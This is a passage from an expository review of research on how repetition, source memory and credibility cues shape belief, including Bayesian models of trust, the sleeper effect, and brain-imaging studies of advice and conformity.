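People can also resist a repeated claim by remembering where it came from. Ian Begg and colleagues (1992) showed people obscure statements and labelled some of them true or false. Participants later accepted many of the false statements, apparently because they recognised a statement but had forgotten its label. They made this mistake more often when they had to do a second task while learning the statements, or when the sources were hard to tell apart. The researchers concluded that familiarity makes a statement seem true whatever its source, and that remembering the source can counteract this.

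In *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors* (2005), Mitchell, Dodson and Schacter looked for this process in the brain. Their statistics imply a sample of 12. In a scanner, participants read trivia statements that were labelled true, labelled false or unlabelled. They then judged those statements and some new ones. This table gives their answers in per cent.

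| Label at first reading | Judged false | No basis to decide | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | 14 | 80 |
| False | 58 | 16 | 26 |
| No label | 19 | 28 | 53 |
| New statement | 17 | 54 | 29 |

People accepted 53 per cent of the unlabelled statements they had read before, against 29 per cent of the new ones. They remembered "true" labels better than "false" ones. The familiarity account predicts this, because a person who forgets the label can still reach the right answer for a true statement. But they accepted only about a quarter of the statements labelled false, no more than of the new ones, so on average the label cancelled the effect of repetition.

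Mitchell and colleagues then compared brain activity during the first reading of each statement. The left hippocampus, which helps to form memories, and the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides were more active for false statements that people later rejected than for those they failed to reject. For true statements, activity did not differ by whether people later judged them correctly. This fits the idea that people need a detailed memory to reject a familiar false statement but not to accept a familiar true one. During the later judgement, no region was more active when people correctly rejected a false statement than when they failed to.

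The sample is very small, and fMRI can't show that either region was necessary. Forgotten labels also can't explain the whole effect, because people judge repeated statements truer even when the statements were never labelled and they recognise nearly all of them as old.

### Signs of fluency in the brain and face

Wang and colleagues (2016), in *On Known Unknowns*, used fMRI to look for signs of fluency in the brain. Participants rated the truth of obscure statements, half of which they had seen earlier. In the perirhinal cortex, a region linked to familiarity, activity rose with truth ratings for repeated statements but not for new ones. No other region showed this pattern. Because earlier research had linked the region to fluency, Wang and colleagues took the result as support for the fluency account. This is a reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process, and a sense of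 recognition could produce the same activity.

In *The face of illusory truth* (2025), Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues measured electrical activity in the facial muscles of 75 students at Heidelberg. The students sorted statements by topic, then judged the truth of half of them ten minutes later and the other half a week later, with new statements mixed in each time. After ten minutes, the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown was less active for repeated statements than for new ones. Less frowning also went with a higher chance of answering "true".

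The frown muscle responds to both mental effort and unpleasant feelings, so less frowning could mean that a statement was easier to read, more pleasant or both. Activity in the smile muscle showed no sign of extra pleasure. Frowning also explained little of the repetition effect. Repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 2.52, and by 2.46 after Stump and colleagues accounted for activity in all three muscles. After a week, repetition no longer had a detectable effect on the face, but it still affected judgements. Facial tension can indicate what someone experiences while reading, but it can't be the main reason repetition works.

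### Repeated exposure and the passage of time

Hassan and Barber tested how belief grows with the number of repetitions. In their second experiment, 57 people saw trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated those statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

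Showing a claim once beforehand raised its truth rating by 0.62 points. Another 26 showings added only 0.61 points, and the differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were not statistically significant. Another experiment, with 51 people and up to nine showings, found a similar curve. In both experiments, truth ratings followed the logarithm of the number of showings more closely than the number itself.

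Diminishing returns fit the fluency account, because the brain's response to a stimulus also changes less with each repetition. They are also compatible with the rational account if people partly discount repeated reports from the same source. Someone who treated 27 showings as 27 independent witnesses should have been almost certain, yet the average rating stayed more than a point below the top of the scale. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the experiments used only true statements and many people dropped out between sessions.

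Repetition can also backfire when it looks like persuasion. Koch and Zerback gave people a newspaper interview that contained the same claim about microcredit up to seven times. Their analysis suggested that repetition in itself made the claim more believable, but also made readers trust the speaker less.

The effect weakens over time but doesn't disappear. Among Stump's participants, the estimated chance of a "true" answer after ten minutes was about 54 per cent for new statements and 75 per cent for repeated ones. After a week, it was 57 and 64 per cent. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline across studies. The unadjusted average effect was 0.46 for an immediate test, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after that. Stump's comparison is the better test of decay because the same people judged comparable statements at both times.

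A delay could also make the effect of repetition either smaller or larger. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that fluency and familiarity should weaken with delay, which predicts a smaller effect. But when the repetition is obvious, people may realise why a statement feels easy to process and discount that feeling. Once they have forgotten where they read the statement, they can no longer discount the feeling, which would make the effect larger.

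### Are some people more susceptible?

Researchers have found the effect in people from 5 to 80 years old. In the studies that Ye and colleagues review, cognitive ability and thinking style make little difference to the effect, even though they affect how readily people believe misinformation in general. Age may matter more, since older people showed a larger effect in Hassan and Barber's first experiment, where participants were 20 to 55 years old.

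Truth ratings rose with repetition for about 85 per cent of people in each of Hassan and Barber's experiments. The others may also be susceptible, because each person's trend was based on only five or six average ratings, and chance could have reversed it. People may still differ in susceptibility even though it is only weakly related to cognitive ability. To find out whether susceptibility is a stable trait, researchers would need to test the same people several times with different statements.

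### Why judging accuracy early helps

Repetition has much less effect when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. In studies where they did so, the unadjusted average effect was 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. People who consider whether a claim is true are more likely to recall relevant facts, and may then store the claim together with any doubts those facts raise. People who rate only how interesting the claim is have little reason to look for errors.

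This explanation implies that judging a claim early should help only people who know enough to spot the error. Consistent with this, Brashier and colleagues found that checking the facts at first exposure reduced the effect when participants had the necessary knowledge. Some people may also remember their first answer and give it again, which would reduce the effect without any better reasoning.

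The protection seems to be brief. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it disappeared after about two days. This may be why Hasher and colleagues found a repetition effect in 1977 even though their participants had judged truth from the start. The sessions were weeks apart, long enough for people to forget their doubts about a statement while it still seemed familiar.

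## How do people judge whether a source can be trusted?

Remembering who made a claim can offset the effect of repetition, but only if the listener judged that person correctly. People make this judgment using credibility cues, which are features of a source or message that help them decide whether to believe it. Examples include a medical degree and a confident tone. Some cues, such as a long record of correct forecasts, are closely tied to accuracy, while others are very easy to fake.

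### The main credibility cues

Researchers usually measure a source's influence by giving everyone the same message and changing only the name attached to it. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 data sets of this kind, with 4,502 participants. Messages from credible sources were 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more persuasive than messages from sources with little credibility, depending on the statistical model. About two weeks later, the gap had shrunk to between 0.21 and 0.23.

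The initial gap is about as large as the average effect of repetition. Much of it seems to come from people discounting bad sources rather than deferring more to good ones. In an earlier meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Kumkale and Albarracín found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no stated source. They presume that readers assumed the unnamed sources were credible, which fits Levine's truth-default theory.

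"Credible" in these studies can mean expert, honest or both. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) showed that apparent honesty can make up for low standing. A convicted criminal had little influence when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was about as persuasive as a prosecutor. A criminal would probably say that prosecutors are too powerful whether or not he believed it, so saying it is weak evidence that he does (a likelihood ratio close to 1). He has little reason to argue that they need more power unless he means it.

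Confidence also makes people more believable, at least until they turn out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail. After the mistake, the less confident witness could even seem more credible than the confident one. The participants were judging calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Later experiments by Tenney and others found that adults make this adjustment but five- and six-year-olds do not, and that adults do it less well while doing a second task. Overconfident people can therefore remain believable if nobody discovers their errors, or if listeners are too busy to take those errors into account.

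People also trust sources that resemble them. *The effect of characteristics of source credibility on consumer behaviour* (Ismagilova, Slade and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 papers on online reviews and found that expertise, trustworthiness and similarity to the reader were all associated with higher perceived credibility. *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact* (Han and Balabanis, 2023) found that followers' attitudes depend on how credible and expert an influencer seems. Both reviews cover how people rate a source and its products, which is only a rough guide to whether they believe a particular claim.

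Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested similarity more directly in *Epistemic Spillovers*. Participants learned about other people's political opinions and saw how well those people sorted geometric shapes. They then chose whom to consult in a shape-sorting task where they were paid for correct answers. Participants wrongly concluded that people who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes, and chose to hear from them. They were also more influenced by these people's answers, even when they had good reason not to be.

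Agreement among several sources should be strong evidence if each source has checked the claim separately. But in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that readers were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on one original source as when each article had its own. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) found that independent sources were more convincing, but only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* reports that even hearing the same source repeatedly can create an impression of consensus.

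### Do cues matter most when people think least?

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, set out in full in 1986, is the best-known theory of when people rely on such cues. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about a message's arguments. People who are able and motivated to do this take the "central route" and are persuaded mainly by good arguments. People who lack the knowledge, time or interest take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Chaiken (1980) developed a similar account, in which people save effort by applying simple rules such as "experts can be trusted".

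Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the idea in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They told 145 students about a proposal to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some heard that their own university might introduce it the following year, and others in ten years' time. The arguments were strong or weak, and came from either a high-school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor. The source had more influence than the quality of the arguments when the exam was ten years away, but less when the students might have to take it themselves.

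Kumkale and colleagues looked across other studies and found this pattern only when people had no existing opinion on the topic. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more persuasive a credible source was than one with little credibility.

| Audience | Immediately | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
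| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people without an opinion, those who knew less about the topic relied more on the source, but knowledge made no statistically significant difference among people who already had an opinion. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that people rely on the source when they have no better guide, and that they usually consider an existing opinion a better guide than a stranger's reputation.

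Personal relevance, the factor that Petty and his colleagues had varied, made no difference in the meta-analysis. Among people with a prior opinion, the effect of the source was 0.31 for topics of little relevance and 0.33 for relevant ones. Only two data sets combined a relevant topic with an audience that had no prior opinion, so the model's prediction for that case remains largely untested.

The studies being compared may differ in other ways, and the researchers had to use the topic and the original reports to infer what participants knew. The meta-analysis also covers only studies that measured opinions at least twice, which excludes many of the experiments behind the model.

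Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson raised another objection in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999). Experimenters usually describe the source in a few words and the arguments at length, which would explain why the source has more influence on people who are barely paying attention. When Kruglanski and Thompson described the source at length instead, its expertise mattered more to people who were thinking hard.

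In Petty and Cacioppo's model, a source can influence even careful thinkers. It can affect how much people think, bias how they interpret an ambiguous argument, or serve as an argument itself. This makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because it can explain an effect of the source at almost any level of thought. The safer conclusion is that sources matter most when people know little about a topic and have not yet formed an opinion.

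### Judging the claim and the source together

People also judge a source by what it claims. If a stranger says that the Moon is hollow, most listeners will become a little more open to the idea and much more doubtful about the stranger. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, 2003) describes how a perfectly rational listener would make both changes at once.

In a simple version of their model, a source either is reliable and always right or is unreliable and answers at random. An unreliable source therefore asserts any given claim half the time, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a listener thinks a source is 80 per cent likely to be reliable, and the source then asserts something the listener considers 10 per cent likely.

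In 1,000 such situations, the source is reliable in 800 and asserts the claim in the 80 of those where the claim is true. In the other 200, it guesses and asserts the claim 100 times, 10 of them correctly. Of these 180 assertions, 80 come from a reliable source, so trust falls from 80 to 44 per cent. The claim is true in 90 of them, so credence in it rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

If the listener already considers the claim 90 per cent likely, the same calculation gives 720 assertions from a reliable source and 100 from a source that is guessing. The listener's trust in the source rises to 88 per cent (720 out of 820), and their confidence in the claim rises to 99 per cent.

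| Credence in the claim beforehand | Credence afterwards | Trust in the source afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 88% |

There is a shortcut for the change in trust:

new odds of reliability = old odds × (credence in the claim ÷ 0.5)

A source therefore gains trust when it asserts anything the listener already thinks more likely than not. Suppose this source begins with five unrelated claims that the listener considers 90 per cent likely. Each claim multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 1.8, so together they raise those odds from 4 to 1 to about 76 to 1. If the source then asserts the claim that the listener considers 10 per cent likely, the listener will consider it 94 per cent likely, compared with 50 per cent without the first five claims.

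None of those five claims has to be true. A source gains as much trust by sharing the listener's mistakes as by sharing their knowledge, and loses trust by correcting a mistake. Someone who found out what the listener believed and repeated it would gain just as much trust. Agreement therefore builds trust even when it is no sign of accuracy, and it supplies the kind of feedback that capture requires.

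People whose beliefs are mostly accurate can still sensibly judge a source by whether it agrees with them. The last example goes wrong because its model includes only two kinds of source and leaves out flatterers. A flatterer would be certain to say what the listener believes, whereas a reliable source would say it only if it were true. For a listener who considers flattery possible, each agreeable claim therefore slightly raises the odds that the source is a flatterer rather than a reliable source.

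In the model Erik Olsson developed with Staffan Angere, sources can have different degrees of reliability, and some can be wrong more often than right. Listeners update their trust in a source and their beliefs together. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), Olsson shows that a group of these listeners can split into opposing camps. Members come to trust those who agree with them and distrust those who don't, so each side discounts the other's evidence even though everyone follows Bayes' rule.

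Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow studied the consequences of misjudging evidence in *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018). They distinguish checking a source's claims against outcomes, such as whether it rained after a forecast of rain, from checking them against one's own expectations. Only the first can reveal errors that the source and the listener share.

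### Do people update this way?

Peter Collins, Hahn and colleagues found that people do update their beliefs about both the claim and its source. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), participants read simple claims from various sources. They spontaneously changed their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was, and gave more weight to claims from sources they considered reliable. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (2016), Adam Harris, Hahn and colleagues found that people's ratings were broadly consistent with numerical predictions from a related model that includes expertise and trustworthiness.

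These experiments support the general pattern better than they support the exact calculation. Participants in the shape-sorting experiment extended trust from politics to an unrelated task, although they had direct evidence of each person's skill. A Bayesian listener might expect well-informed people to be good at several things, but should have used that evidence to correct the expectation.

A source can also gain trust through repetition, without being accurate. If repeating a claim makes it seem more likely, a person who asserts it should seem more reliable too. In the simple model, raising credence in a claim from 50 to 60 per cent before the source asserts it would raise trust in the source from 80 to 83 per cent.

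*Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on whether repeating a statement makes its source seem more credible. In the first, 90 people saw 20 repeated and 20 unrepeated statements from 40 individuals. They rated the repeated statements as truer and the people who made them as more credible. In the second, 65 participants judged new, unrepeated statements from the same sources. They found these statements more credible when the source had earlier appeared with a repeated statement.

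In both experiments, people had first rated how true the statements were. When Mattavelli and colleagues dropped this step in a third experiment with 180 people, they did not find the effect. In a fourth, with 435 people, the effect appeared regardless of what participants had been doing when they saw the statements with their sources. The largest experiment supports the effect, but the third suggests it may be small or easy to disrupt. The effect may also reverse when the repetition is too obvious, as in Koch and Zerback's newspaper experiment, where readers trusted a speaker less for repeating himself.

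### When people remember the message but not its source

Someone who rejects a claim because of its source may accept it weeks later. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) noticed this in American soldiers during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film affected their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed increase the sleeper effect.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, gave 61 people articles about antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The source of each article was either trustworthy or untrustworthy. For the submarine article, the source was either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

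After four weeks, the trustworthy source's advantage over the untrustworthy one fell from 0.83 standard deviations to 0.17 on the topic of submarines. It also fell sharply for antihistamines and steel. The source's trustworthiness had made almost no difference to opinions about cinemas. The advantage shrank partly because trustworthy sources lost influence. Agreement with the untrustworthy sources rose by 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations, but none of the four increases was statistically significant on its own.

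Hovland and Weiss expected people to forget who had written the articles. But participants could often still name the source when asked, so the researchers proposed that the link between message and source had weakened. Someone might remember reading an article in Pravda and also remember its argument about submarines, but not think of Pravda when submarines come up.

Later researchers had so much trouble reproducing the effect that some advised giving up on it. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988, *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*) call it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". They ran 16 experiments and repeated an earlier successful one to find out when it occurs. It mostly appeared when people learned that the source was unreliable after, rather than before, reading the message.

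Kumkale and Albarracín reached a similar conclusion from 72 data sets with 2,480 participants. On average, agreement with a discredited message rose by only 0.08 standard deviations over time. Opinions drifted by the same amount among people who received no message, so the message can't explain the rise. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by about 0.21 standard deviations. In the typical experiment, then, the gap in persuasion between credible and discredited sources narrows mainly because the credible ones become less persuasive.

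The increase was larger, averaging 0.25, when people had the knowledge and motivation to think about the message and learned only afterwards that they should distrust it. They had probably absorbed the arguments by then, whereas readers who know from the start that the source is poor can discount each argument as they read it.

Memory for the source also seems to matter. In 11 data sets that measured it, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered the reason for doubt. Kelman and Hovland (1953) asked participants for their opinions again after three weeks, first reminding some of them who the speaker had been. The credible speaker's advantage grew from 0.35 to 0.75 standard deviations with the reminder and fell to 0.02 without it.

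Zhou and colleagues got a different result from reminders in five experiments in China, which Petrova (2025) describes in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. Readers were less likely to believe true health headlines that opened with words like "Shocking!", but their belief rose over the following weeks, even when the researchers showed them the original opening again. Repetition may have contributed, since people rated the same claims twice. A sensational word may also be a weaker reason for doubt than a dishonest speaker, so a reminder of it has less effect.

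### Are people vigilant or easily led?

Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have evolved ways of guarding against misinformation. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by deceiving them, and listeners would eventually do better to stop listening. Since people still communicate, they must filter what they hear well enough to benefit on average. According to Sperber and colleagues, people do this by judging whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and by checking whether the claim fits what they already believe.

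Preschoolers already judge people by how accurate they have been. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007), children watched two adults name familiar objects, one of whom made more mistakes. The adults then gave different names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds preferred the name from the more accurate adult, even when both had made mistakes. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the adults had been right every time.

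Young children's trust is not always so selective. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Jaswal, Croft and colleagues had an adult repeatedly tell three-year-olds the wrong location of a hidden sticker. The children kept believing the adult, but they learned to ignore an arrow that pointed to the wrong place. This suggests that young children have a strong tendency to trust what people say and learn to override it as they grow older.

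In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier argues that adults are not gullible, and that most propaganda and advertising has little effect unless it agrees with what people already think or want. He also cites research showing that people who receive advice give too much weight to their own opinion. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined such experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* and found that people move about 39 per cent of the way from their own first estimate to an adviser's. If the person and the adviser are equally well informed, moving halfway would usually be more accurate.

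This is good evidence that people don't simply defer to others, but it doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad. Kourken Michaelian argued in *In Defence of Gullibility* (2010) that if people are little better than chance at spotting lies, as Bond and DePaulo found, their vigilance can't be what makes testimony reliable. It may be reliable because most speakers are honest. Sperber replied in 2013 that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant. A listener who misses a lie may discover it later and tell other people, so lying is still risky.

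Sperber's reply depends on listeners eventually learning whether a source was right. They often do when the source is a neighbour or a mechanic, and an unreliable one then loses their trust. When they never find out, they have to judge the source by how it presents itself and whether it agrees with them. Checking a claim against existing beliefs protects people from implausible falsehoods, but it also makes them more likely to trust a source that tells them what they already think.

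## What does the brain do when a trusted source speaks?

People can adjust how much they trust a source when they find out whether it was right. The brain could do this with the same learning rule that it may use to estimate how rewarding an option is. Suppose someone expects an adviser to be right 80 per cent of the time, and the next tip is wrong. The prediction error is −0.8. The person's estimate of the adviser's reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.72 if the learning rate is 0.1, or to 0.40 if it is 0.5.

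*Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* raises the open question of whether social learning has its own brain areas or uses areas that handle learning in general.

### Learning about an adviser

In *Associative learning of social value* (2008), Behrens, Hunt and colleagues scanned people's brains while they repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of paying out changed. Before each choice, participants saw a recommendation from someone who might be trying to help or mislead them. They used each result to learn about both the options and the adviser.

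The brain seemed to process information from rewards and information about the adviser in similar ways but in parallel. One part of the anterior cingulate cortex tracked learning from rewards, and a neighbouring part tracked learning about the adviser. Activity in each part was also related to how much that kind of information influenced a participant's choices. The two kinds of information seemed to come together in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when participants made a decision.

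Other signals appear in regions that are active when people think about other minds. When people learn about a partner's reputation, activity in the superior temporal sulcus and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex varies with their prediction errors, according to *Counterfactual Choice and Learning in a Neural Network*.

One bad tip should matter little if an adviser's intentions are steady, but a lot if the adviser may have switched from helping to misleading. *How dopamine shapes trust beliefs* (Schuster and Lamm, 2025) describes an experiment by Diaconescu and colleagues (2017) in which an adviser's intentions fluctuated. Errors in predicting whether a tip would be valid were associated with activity in the midbrain, where many dopamine neurons lie, and in regions linked to thinking about other minds. Errors in predicting how the adviser's intentions would change were associated with activity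 in the anterior cingulate cortex and the basal forebrain, which supplies another chemical, acetylcholine.

These results fit the idea that people learn about a source much as they learn about anything else that can turn out well or badly. But participants in both experiments could find out whether the advice had been good, which people often can't do outside the laboratory.

### Dopamine and how readily trust changes

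Schuster and Lamm connect the learning rate to certainty. In the models they review, a person combines an old belief with new evidence, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. One kind gesture may change someone's mind about an acquaintance they barely know, but it will have little effect if they are sure the acquaintance is hostile. Schuster and Lamm propose that dopamine helps to set these weights as well as signalling reward.

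Some evidence suggests that dopamine has a role beyond reward. In an fMRI study by Nour and colleagues (2018), activity in dopamine-rich parts of the midbrain reflected surprises that changed people's beliefs, but not surprises that carried no useful information. fMRI can't detect dopamine itself, but Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured its release directly in rats and found that it followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. Such a signal could in principle help a person learn whether a source is accurate, even when no reward is involved.

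Drug experiments can test whether dopamine affects trust. *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs* (Mikus, Eisenegger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment using the trust game, in which a participant decides how much money to give a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee either returns some or keeps it all. Men who had taken a drug that blocks two types of dopamine receptor changed their beliefs about the trustee more readily. Barnby and colleagues (2024) found that a different blocker similarly made people's beliefs more changeable, and also made them less certain that others meant to harm them.

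These results are hard to explain with a simple theory in which dopamine increases the weight of new evidence, because blocking it should have made people learn less. Schuster and Lamm favour an inverted-U relationship, in which too much or too little dopamine disrupts learning. That could explain the results, but it could also explain the opposite results unless researchers know where each person was on the curve before taking the drug. The experiments are good evidence that dopamine affects how stable trust is, but the mechanism remains uncertain.

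### When reputation outweighs experience

People may learn less from what someone does if they already think they know what that person is like. Delgado and colleagues (2005) had participants play the trust game with fictional partners described beforehand as having good, neutral or bad character. All the partners returned money equally often, yet participants kept trusting the "good" one more. Activity in the caudate differed between good and bad outcomes with the neutral partner, but only weakly with the bad partner and not with the good one.

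Participants had only a short description to go on, but they kept favouring the good partner as evidence accumulated. Learning slowly about someone with a good reputation may be reasonable when that reputation rests on a long record, since one disappointment is weak evidence against it. Fouragnan and colleagues (2013) found reduced updating even when a previously cooperative partner broke the participant's trust. They suggest that prefrontal regions may dampen the caudate's response.

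In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009), Bradley Doll and colleagues gave people false information about one of a set of symbols, then had them learn by trial and error which symbols were more likely to be correct. People continued to favour the symbol they had been misinformed about, despite feedback that should have put them off it.

There are two likely explanations. People might learn the symbol's true value but override it when they choose. Or the instruction might distort the learning itself, so that they give more weight to outcomes that agree with it than to outcomes that contradict it. The second explanation fitted the behaviour better. A distortion of this kind can make an error permanent. If a symbol pays out with probability *p*, and the person has a learning rate of *a* for wins and *b* for losses, the estimate settles around:

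*p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose people are told that a symbol is good, but it pays out only 40 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, their estimate of how often it pays out settles around 0.67, however long they continue. With equal rates, it would settle around 0.4, and the false instruction would eventually stop affecting their estimate.

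In *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias* (2011), Doll, Hutchison and Frank found that a gene variant associated with prefrontal dopamine predicted how long people stuck to the false instruction, and that variants associated with striatal dopamine predicted how much it distorted their learning. Studies of single genes in small samples have often failed to replicate, so the behavioural finding is stronger than the genetic one.

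In Doll's experiments, following the instruction led participants to choose worse options even though they had evidence that it was wrong, so the effect went beyond saving effort. The experiments did not involve brain scans, so they can't show that any region became less active.

### An expert next to a product

A trusted source can also influence what people remember. In *Brain mechanisms of persuasion*, Klucharev, Smidts and Fernández (2008) scanned people's brains while showing them celebrities paired with products. Sometimes the celebrity was an expert on the product, as a tennis champion would be on sports shoes. Seeing a product with an expert just once lastingly improved people's memory of it and their attitude towards it.

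Klucharev and colleagues compared brain activity when people first saw products they later remembered with activity for products they later forgot. An expert strengthened this difference in the hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus. The expert also affected activity in the caudate that predicted people's later attitudes. The researchers suggest that experts persuade partly by changing how valuable an object seems. But the caudate is also involved in other kinds of learning, so activity there is only weak evidence of a change in perceived value.

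Left prefrontal and temporal areas were also more active with experts, which Klucharev and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were thinking more about what the product meant. If so, the experts did not persuade people by making them think less.

But trust may not explain the memory effect. People tend to remember related things better than unrelated ones, and a tennis champion and sports shoes are related. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need to compare the expert with someone equally associated with the product but not knowledgeable about it, such as a ball boy.

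### Does advice replace a person's own judgement?

The best-known evidence that people let an expert think for them comes from Engelmann, Capra and colleagues (2009), in *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk*. They scanned the brains of 24 people, mostly undergraduates, as they chose between a guaranteed payment and a lottery for 1,000 experimental yen (16 US dollars). The chance of winning ranged from 1 to 99 per cent.

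On half the trials, participants saw advice from Charles Noussair, an economics professor and one of the paper's authors, whose credentials they had read. His advice was very cautious. He recommended accepting any certain payment of 200 yen or more, even over a 99 per cent chance of 1,000 yen. The table shows how often participants' choices matched his recommendation and how long they took to choose. When the advice was hidden, a match means they chose what he would have recommended.

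| Choice | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 72.8% (3.17 seconds) | 64.1% (3.23 seconds) |
| Went against it | 27.2% (4.56 seconds) | 35.9% (4.09 seconds) |

Seeing the advice raised agreement by about 9 percentage points. It also made participants more inclined to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, in line with the expert's strategy. This second result is less certain, because another estimation method gave a smaller change, with a confidence interval that included zero.

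When participants had no advice, activity in several brain regions rose with the value of the lottery or of the certain payment. The researchers found no such increases when participants had the expert's advice, and concluded that the expert had "offloaded" the calculation of value from the participant's brain.

But failing to find a signal in 24 people is weak evidence that it was absent. A direct comparison of the two conditions did show that most of these regions responded less to a 99 per cent chance of winning when advice was present. However, the researchers had selected the regions because their activity tracked value *without* advice. Some regions would have passed that test partly by luck, which makes the signal without advice look stronger than it was.

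The response times also suggest that participants didn't simply leave the decision to the expert. They took an average of about 3.5 seconds per choice with or without advice, though reading the advice may have used up any time they saved. They rejected more than a quarter of the recommendations. With advice, activity was higher in the temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which are linked to thinking about other people's minds. Participants may have been trying to work out the expert's strategy, which they had to infer from his recommendations.

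*Regional Brain Changes Occurring during Disobedience to “Experts” in Financial Decision-Making* compared advice from experts with advice from peers. Brain activity differed more between trials without advice and trials with it in the expert group, in areas including the frontal lobe and the thalamus. The researchers suggest that people obeyed the expert by reflex, whether the advice was good or bad, and so made an effort only when they had no advice. The peer group mostly discounted the advice and may have made a similar effort with or without it. The results are consistent with expert advice saving people effort, but lower activity can't show that they obeyed by reflex. They might have briefly checked the advice, found it reasonable and stopped there.

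Neither experiment shows clearly that participants lost the ability to spot bad advice. Following an economist on a question about risk can be a sensible way to save effort, even if this economist was too cautious. To test whether participants had lost that ability, researchers would need the expert to make some obvious mistakes, such as recommending 200 yen over a guaranteed 1,000. If participants followed those recommendations too, they would have stopped checking the advice.

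*The power of charisma* (2011), by Schjoedt and colleagues, reports a more dramatic fall in activity. About 20 Christians and a similar number of secular people listened to recorded prayers in a scanner. The experimenters told them that some of the speakers were Christians with healing powers, though none was known for such powers. When the Christians listened to the supposed healers, activity fell in their medial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, regions involved in deliberate thought. Those with a larger fall later rated the speakers as more charismatic and reported a stronger sense of God's presence.

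The speakers had no special powers, so the listeners' beliefs about them must have made the difference. But listeners might have been relaxed or absorbed in the prayer, or found it easy to follow, and a prayer contains few claims to check. The experiment did not test whether listeners would accept a false statement from a healer that they would reject from someone else. Behavioural experiments on leadership have not found that charisma makes people worse at detecting false information, although it may lead them to remember less of what the leader said.

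### Agreeing with a group

People may treat disagreement with others as a sign that they have made a mistake. Klucharev and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*. Women rated the attractiveness of faces, then saw what they thought was the average rating from a large group. When they later rated the faces again, their ratings moved towards the group's. Disagreement with the group raised activity in part of the medial frontal cortex and lowered it in the ventral striatum, as a negative prediction error would. Larger changes in activity were followed by more conformity.

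Some of the movement toward the group's opinion may have other causes. Someone who gives a face an unusually high rating will probably give it a lower one next time. The group's rating can't be much higher than one already near the top of the scale, so this drop can look like conformity. Conformity experiments therefore need a comparison with faces that people rate twice without seeing a group opinion.

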